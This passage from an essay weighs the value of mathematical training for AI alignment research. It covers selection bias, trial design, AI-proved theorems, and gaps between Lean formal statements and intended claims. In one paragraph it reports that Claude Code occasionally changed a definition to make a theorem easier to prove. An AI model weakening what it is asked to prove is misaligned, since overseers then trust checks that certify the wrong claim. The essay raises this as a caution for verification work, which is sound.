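These programmes mostly offer mathematicians theory, while the employers MATS interviewed mostly wanted people to run experiments. A mathematician who wants an experimental job will probably have to learn the engineering elsewhere, for example through the short projects Nanda recommends to newcomers.

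### Why success stories prove little

People who choose mathematics and finish a degree in it may have been unusually good at abstract reasoning before they started, so successful alignment researchers with mathematics degrees might have done just as well after studying something else.

Suppose 30% of people with high general ability succeed in alignment research, compared with 10% of everyone else, and that mathematical training makes no difference. If 60% of the mathematicians who enter the field have high ability, compared with 20% of other entrants, then 22% of the mathematicians and 14% of the others will succeed. The mathematicians do better in this example only because more of them have high ability.

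Failures are also hard to count. A mathematician who spends a year on alignment, gets nowhere and returns to number theory may leave no public trace. If five mathematicians had well-known successes, we couldn't estimate the success rate without knowing whether ten had tried or 500.

Programmes also choose people they expect to succeed, which makes their results harder to interpret. In a 2024 report, yams and colleagues say MATS finds it more reliable to select applicants who are "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch. If its mathematicians do well, this may mainly show that MATS is good at choosing them.

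Selection can also make mathematicians look worse. For example, a programme might admit everyone who has at least two of three strengths: mathematics, coding and research experience. If half of the applicants have each strength, independently of the others, then only two-thirds of the participants with mathematical training can code, while all of those without it can, because they needed both other strengths to get in. An observer who met only the participants might conclude that studying mathematics makes people bad at coding, although the two were unrelated among the applicants. Some of the complaints about mathematicians could have arisen this way.

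### A fairer comparison

A randomized trial would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could recruit people who already know some machine learning and randomly assign half of them to a term of proof-based mathematics and statistics. The others would spend the same number of hours on engineering practice. Everyone would then work on similar empirical projects with similar mentors. Judges who didn't know who was in which group would score the results, ideally after trying to reproduce them. The analysis would have to include people who dropped out.

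The same trial could test the complaints about mathematicians. The researchers could record how long each participant took to run a first experiment, and whether participants gave up a favourite hypothesis when the data contradicted it. They could also plant errors in a paper and see who found them.

The trial would need many participants. With 60 people in each group and the usual 5% significance threshold, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 74%. Detecting a rise to 60% would take about 385 people per group, far more than any of the programmes above could teach at once.

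A term of mathematics is also a poor substitute for a degree, and assigning people to degrees at random is impractical. To study longer training, researchers could follow everyone who applies to several programmes, including those rejected. They would test applicants' coding and reasoning at the start, record their research experience, and later compare people with similar scores who had studied different subjects. This comparison would still not account for differences in motivation. If years of mathematics improve reasoning, comparing only people who reason equally well would also hide part of the benefit.

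## What is mathematical skill worth when AI systems prove theorems?

A trial like that would take years, and the value of mathematical training could change before it ended. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lance Fortnow wrote the next day on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that the company had formulated its results fully in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude.

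AI systems also produce less famous results in bulk. On October 6 OpenAI published 722 articles with new results from many branches of mathematics. The company says its models worked for an average of three hours on each (Benjamin Friedman, *Human skepticism and formal verification*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

### Cheap knowledge and cheap derivations

Of the four skills that people call mathematical maturity, knowledge has lost the most value. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a professor in Geneva, writes in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026) that frontier models have encyclopedic knowledge of his field, while he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues needed a conversation at a party to connect their networks with representation theory. A team in the same position could now describe its plots to a model and ask which branch of algebra might explain them.

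AI systems also make derivations easy. Someone who never studied covariance matrices can ask a model to derive the best linear probe for two clouds of activations, or the standard error of a paired comparison. They can even get some of the rigor of a proof by asking which assumption each step uses and what happens without it. This is a serious argument that the mathematician's advantage is shrinking, since much of that advantage was the ability to do these things unaided.

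But someone still has to judge the answer. Najib Idrissi writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that he uses language models heavily in his mathematical research. When an argument looks promising, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't accept an argument just because they agree with it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which introduces a family of open models, notes that models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental error that takes an expert a long time to find. Eriksson's experiment, in which a meaningless equation impressed many readers, is more worrying when anyone can produce pages of plausible equations in a few minutes.

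### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker helps with this problem because it rejects invalid proofs, however plausible they sound. But it checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may differ from the one a person wanted to prove.

This is what goes wrong with Levine's hypothetical inequality tool, which proves a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Suppose, for example, that the mathematician wants a single constant *C* that works for lists of numbers of every length:

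There is a *C* such that, for every *n* and all *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ)² ≤ *C*(*a*₁² + … + *a*ₙ²).

This is false. If all *n* numbers are 1, the left side is *n*² and the right side is *Cn*, so *C* would have to be at least as large as every *n*. But the tool could prove a similar statement:

For every *n*, there is a *C* such that, for all *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, (*a*₁ + … + *a*ₙ)² ≤ *C*(*a*₁² + … + *a*ₙ²).

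The second statement is true, since we can take *C* = *n*, and the checker correctly accepts its proof. It differs from the first only in whether "there is a *C*" comes before or after "for every *n*". Confusing the order matters in a safety claim too. "For every attack, some monitor detects it" is much weaker than "a single monitor detects every attack", and a developer needs the stronger claim because they have to choose the monitor before seeing the attack.

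Errors in definitions are just as easy to miss. Suppose a theorem states that a model's failure rate is below 1%, and the Lean file defines the rate as failures divided by tests. If the file treats the rate as a natural number, Lean rounds down, and a model that fails 499 of 500 tests has a failure rate of 0. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes how an AI system could make this kind of mistake by leaving out one annotation, which turns "3/2 = 1.5" into the provable statement "3/2 = 1". Using real numbers fixes the rounding, but Lean defines division by zero as zero, so a model that nobody has tested also has a failure rate of 0 unless the theorem requires at least one test.

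These mistakes are dangerous because they make the statement easier to prove. Kevin Buzzard gives an example of the opposite kind in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is as the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Anyone who tries to prove it will fail and probably find out why.

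An AI system's attempt at a proof can succeed because the formal statement is too weak. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that a system called Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof. Buzzard also looked at the Lean code that came with 290 of OpenAI's results and found that, for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so.

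People could check the statement of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding the proof. Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had examined it carefully. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that volunteers put it in a separate file and used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge's library proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day after its release.

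Other statements are much longer. An AI system has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them from an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. A theorem about AI safety would probably be closer to this case than to the Riemann hypothesis, because no library contains an expert-approved definition of an honest model.

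### Lean in AI safety

Researchers have begun to check safety results in Lean, and some state what the check covers. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates confidence in the derivation, which Lean provides, from confidence that the result applies to a deployed system, which depends on further assumptions. A reader therefore has to trust the definitions and those assumptions as well as Lean. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper about coding agents that improve themselves, Lean checks every main result, but the paper assumes the statistical claims without deriving them. If those claims are false for a real agent, the proofs are still correct but don't establish anything about that agent.

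The same paper includes "non-vacuity witnesses" for some results, which are examples showing that a theorem's conditions can all hold at once. They guard against contradictory assumptions. If a theorem assumes both that a model fails less than 1% of the time and that it fails more than 2% of the time, any conclusion follows, and Lean will accept the proof.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proposes that suitable machine-learning theory, especially self-contained results about toy models, should increasingly come with a Lean proof. This seems worthwhile, since a formal check would have exposed the error in the original proof for Adam. The formal statement would also have included the theorem's convexity assumption, but the check would not have shown that this assumption fails for the neural networks people were training. Compact proofs of a network's accuracy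 leave a smaller gap between theorem and practice because they use the network's actual weights, but someone still has to decide which inputs the proof should cover.

A proposal on the funding site Manifund, *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, suggests dividing the work accordingly. Its author, a mathematician who has been through MATS, would write the definitions and theorem statements without AI help and leave most of the proofs to AI systems. Each file would include small lemmas that test whether the definitions behave as expected. In the failure-rate example, one such lemma could be that 499 failures in 500 tests give a rate of 0.998. This lemma would fail at once under the faulty definition. The author has seen Claude Code occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The plan works best when statements are much shorter than their proofs, which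 may not be true of claims about real AI systems.

### When AI supplies the mathematics

Levine's collection of AI-written problems began one night in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of them while he slept. He then asked a model from another company, GPT-5.6 Sol, to check whether the problems were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety. Those that passed became the starting list for his public repository, which accepts corrections and solutions. A companion project, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, collects Lean proofs of relevant results and publishes verdicts on proposed solutions.

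During this audit, Sol found a gap in Andrew Critch's published 2019 proof of a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Critch had used the theorem to argue that two copies of a FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length will cooperate if the limit is high enough. Sol proposed a repair, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis the same month. Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version in Lean, but for a proof system designed for the purpose, so someone still has to show that a standard system meets the theorem's condition.

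This is good evidence that AI can apply the rigor of mathematical proof to alignment theory. The error had been in a logic journal for seven years. But the theorem is about programs that search for proofs, and repairing it doesn't make it more relevant to trained networks.

A second example is *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post from MATS with the alignment researcher Richard Ngo as mentor. It uses game theory to model conflicts between a person's present and future selves, and its author says the mathematics was developed with substantial AI assistance. This suggests that a newcomer with an idea no longer needs to work out all the mathematics alone, though one post can't show how often the result is useful.

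### How well do models find errors in papers?

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested frontier models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, which supports Idrissi's habit of consulting several models. But combining their reports also combines their false alarms. Litvak didn't measure those, and a tool can catch more errors just by flagging more sentences.

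In all seven errors that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Seven is a small number, and psychology papers are unlike alignment theory. But a missing assumption is also an omission, and much of the difficulty in applying theorems to trained models comes from assumptions that a paper doesn't emphasize or state.

Planted errors may also differ from the ones researchers make. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) extends the method to 74 papers from eight fields, including mathematics and machine learning, but uses a language model to choose and write the errors. Those could be the kinds of error that language models recognize most easily.

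FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, written by experts and maintained by Epoch AI. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review in May flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers went through the set, Epoch revised 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, changing 42% of the set in all. The models had evidently pointed to a real problem that the original checks missed, but the totals don't show how many of the models' objections were right, or which errors only people found.

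Finding an error is also different from knowing whether it matters. *K2-Horizon* reports that models tend to confuse serious errors with harmless typos, since both can involve only a couple of symbols. It also notes that much of a paper, especially in applied mathematics, describes and motivates the results in ordinary language. A Lean proof doesn't cover those passages. In the reward-hacking paper by Skalse and colleagues, for example, the theorem about stochastic policies was correct, but the abstract misstated it.

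*KAPPA* (2026) describes agents that She and Wang built to check proofs in statistics papers with Lean. According to the paper, a language model can read a proof in minutes, but its verdict is "another informal argument that someone has to check". KAPPA links each verdict to Lean files that anyone can rerun. It takes hours to check a research paper this way, which is acceptable for a theorem that a safety case depends on.

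### Is taste still scarce?

The mathematician who claimed that nobody has better taste than mathematicians based that claim on these changes. If language models can do the matrix multiplication, people mainly contribute by judging which questions to ask and which formalizations are most elegant.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, makes a more modest case. He directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning and already expected in March that AI would soon prove theorems better than people. He argues that precise language and abstraction matter as much as ever because they let people ask an AI system an exact question and demand an answer they can check for themselves. Levine's tool makes this plausible, since users must be able to distinguish the two statements about *C* to ask for the right one.

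A good formalization can also open up a subject to research. The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million, hopes that formalizing some intuitive ideas in AI security will make them tractable, as defining entropy did for information theory. For similar reasons, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians give less credit for proving a result first, particularly when AI could have supplied the argument easily, and more for new questions and clear explanations.

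None of this shows that mathematicians have the right taste for alignment experiments. Elegance is a poor guide there, because language models use some elegant structures, such as circles for the days of the week, but do arithmetic with a mixture of heuristics. Avigad's argument is about precision, which engineers and statisticians can learn too.

Taste may not stay scarce either. Avigad himself writes that AI is moving towards the insights and broad generalizations that mathematicians have been proud of. The evidence from the Riemann proof is mixed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, but he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Expert guidance still seemed to matter for the hardest problem. Torres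 cites a report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt.

In experiments, AI agents have already outperformed experienced researchers at developing training methods that reduce alignment failures. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reports that, across ten failures including deception and sycophancy, the agents' methods closed more of the gap between the starting model and perfect performance than the researchers' ideas did. Anthropic chose these problems partly because proxies can measure success on them.

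Many alignment problems don't come with such a measure. The Manifund proposal acknowledges that theoretical AI safety is currently shorter on good definitions and conjectures than on proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system. Mathematical training should help people criticize a proposed definition, but they also need to know how the system will be used. In Levine's example, the inequality tool scores well because its benchmark is full of short, standard problems, while the mathematician needs one difficult lemma. Even if every proof in the benchmark were correct, the score would be a poor guide to whether the tool can help the mathematician.
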